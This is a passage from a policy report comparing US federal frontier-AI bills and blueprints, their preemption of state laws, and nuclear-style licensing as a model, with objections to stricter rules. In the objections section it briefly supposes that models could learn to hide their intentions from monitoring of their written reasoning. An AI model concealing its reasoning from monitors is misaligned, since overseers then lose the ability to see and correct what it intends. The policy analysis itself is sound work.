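The bill also drops the whistleblower protections that were in the June draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds this odd because any employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary through the bill's own channel and then be fired for it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill this gap but has not become law. It covers contractors and would apply regardless of a company's compute or revenue. It would also protect people who report security lapses that could let a foreign entity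 acquire AI technology, and a poorly guarded training method could count as such a lapse.

Two other proposals responded to the year's incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act would require leading developers to be able to slow down or shut off their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office. Sara Jacobs's office announced the SAFE AI Act on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would include safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers. Its sponsors have published an outline but are still writing the bill.

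### Blueprints from companies and advocates

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a nonbinding blueprint for federal legislation. Earlier, in March 2025, OpenAI and Google both urged the White House to support federal rules that would override state laws on frontier models. That July, Anthropic suggested that a federal transparency law identify large companies by measures such as yearly revenue of about $100 million or research and capital spending of about $1 billion.

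Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that all three companies had walked back or worked around their own commitments.

ARI's own blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, followed in August. It would cover a company that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It has no revenue test, so it would cover the young laboratory if its training run cost $300 million. Neither the blueprint nor the FRONTIER Act would cover a company that spends $1.5 billion on research but never trains a model that large.

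The blueprint treats internal use as deployment. Federal examiners would check whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. A permanent team would examine the company's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could later take over some of the work of checking that a company follows its framework, but never the work of judging whether the framework is good enough.

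Its rules on the direction of research go further than any enacted law. Every quarter, companies would confidentially report how much of their AI research they had automated, including the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people review. Suppose autonomous work grows from 30 to 55 percent of a company's research computing between March and June, while human review falls from one output in 20 to one in 200. The regulator would see both changes. If they amounted to a material shift, the company would have to report the shift within four business days of discovering it.

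Theft gets less attention. Every framework must cover five risks: weapons, hacking, automated research, manipulation and loss of control. These all concern what a model can do or help people do. The list does not include insiders or stolen training methods, although an examiner might come across either.

| Proposal | Trigger | What it would regulate | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
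| Risk Evaluation Act | Model above 10^26 operations | Federal testing of models | Senate bill, no sign of progress beyond committee |
| Great American AI Act | Large frontier developer, over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frameworks, licensed auditors, retaliation | Discussion draft; frontier rules developed into the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | Model above 10^26, plus revenue and AI spending | Frameworks, audits, governance, emergency suspension | House bill, no sign of progress beyond committee |
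| SAFE AI Act | Bill text not yet published | Frameworks, incident reports, emergency powers | Outline |
| ARI's blueprint | Model of at least 10^26, plus $100 million in yearly training costs | Safety standards, inspections, automated research | Proposal |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | No compute or revenue test | Retaliation against staff and contractors | Bill |

### Whether federal law would displace the state laws

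The state laws remain in force for now. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

The June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace all three frontier laws. Trahan's office instead said the draft would "federalize" them, since much of their content would become national law. The draft preserved general laws and common-law claims, which would include negligence.

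The FRONTIER Act has a narrower preemption clause, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic frontier risks. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets, although the word "new" might seem to spare existing laws. The whistleblower sections in California and Illinois may survive, because the summary doesn't list retaliation among the displaced subjects. The advocacy group Public Knowledge backed the bill after the clause was narrowed, according to a release from Lori Trahan's office. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected to the preemption.

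If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, developers would have until March 1, 2028, to publish their federal frameworks. The summary gives no delayed start date for preemption. Unless the final text adds one, companies could spend up to a year with no state or federal duty to publish a framework.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would let states go further than federal law. ARI's blueprint would too, but it would count compliance with a federal rule as compliance with a state rule if the federal rule covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. Meeting a five-day federal deadline for reporting incidents could then satisfy California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one.

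### How the United States licenses nuclear plants

Most of these proposals add duties to a law about models, whereas nuclear regulation approves the product and the site separately. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified the design of the AP1000 reactor for use anywhere in the country, but the company that wanted to build two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia still needed a license for that site, which it received in 2012. The site review covered matters that the design review could not, such as local hazards and the operator's organization, guards and emergency plans.

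The checks continued after a plant opened. Under the rules in force in early 2025, anyone with unescorted access to a plant's protected areas had to pass a background investigation and a psychological assessment, and supervisors had to watch for worrying changes in behavior afterward. Control-room operators could normally work no more than 72 hours in a week. A mock attack force tested the guards at least every three years, and a plant's defenses had to account for attackers with inside help.

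Operators could make many changes without permission, but they needed prior approval for any change that would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident or make a security or emergency plan less effective. Under a similar rule, an AI company would need approval before abolishing its safety committee, and couldn't just explain the decision 30 days later.

A plant also had to notify the commission within eight hours of finding a main safety barrier seriously degraded, even if nothing had leaked. Inspectors worked at the site full time, could go almost anywhere without delay, and could forbid staff to tell others that an inspector had arrived. At an AI company, such an inspector could ask to see badge records, a vendor's access rights or the back of a conference-room television, even if the company's framework didn't mention them.

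The comparison with nuclear plants has limits. A nuclear plant is a fenced site whose risk estimates draw on decades of operating data, while an AI company works across rented data centers and employees' laptops. Nobody can yet calculate whether a new training method more than minimally increases the chance of a catastrophe. The burden of the nuclear rules is also disputed. In May 2025, Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite them, complaining that only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

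### The case against going further

Delay could cost a company far more than fees. The commission charged each reactor about $5 million a year, plus hourly fees for some work, and $5 million is less than 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $3 billion. If a new model would bring in $5 million a day, a 60-day review would cost the company $300 million, and customers would wait two months for any security improvements. Approving each change in advance would be nearly impossible for an internal model that engineers retrain every day. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the June draft.

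Oversight also puts sensitive information in more places where it could be stolen. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Department demand a model's weights, but sets no standard for protecting them on government computers. In 2020, hackers whom the US government linked to Russia got into the Energy and Commerce departments through a software vendor. The June draft would have let every state attorney general opt in to receive all the nonpublic information that developers and auditors produced. Regulators can reduce the risk by reading documents at the company, as Illinois's auditors may have to. The risk also depends on what regulators collect, since a report that a theft has happened reveals much less than a copy of the training method.

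The government may also have too few staff. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would have licensed the auditors under the June draft, has a budget of about $15 million. At $300,000 per employee, that pays for about 50 people, or ten for each of five leading companies. The draft would have raised the budget to $100 million a year, enough for about 330 people. The FRONTIER Act's summary lists no section on funding, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the Under Secretary's post.

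A strict testing rule can become a formality if the agency responsible for the tests lacks staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that would require CAISI to test models before release, but would let developers go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. An understaffed agency would miss many deadlines. The paper adds that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private assessment industry. That is a good reason to hire examiners before writing rules that depend on them.

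The last objection is that a law can keep requiring methods that no longer work. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules from a Washington think tank, finds that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. A detailed rule requiring companies to monitor models' written reasoning, for example, could keep them paying for it after models had learned to hide their intentions, leaving less money for something better. ARI would have regulators update their standards regularly and let technical requirements change as long as safety margins don't shrink, but regulators would need a way to measure those margins.

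Negligence law avoids this problem because judges apply a general standard to each case. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, which would have received the weather forecast. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. However, the court could impose liability only after the barges had sunk.
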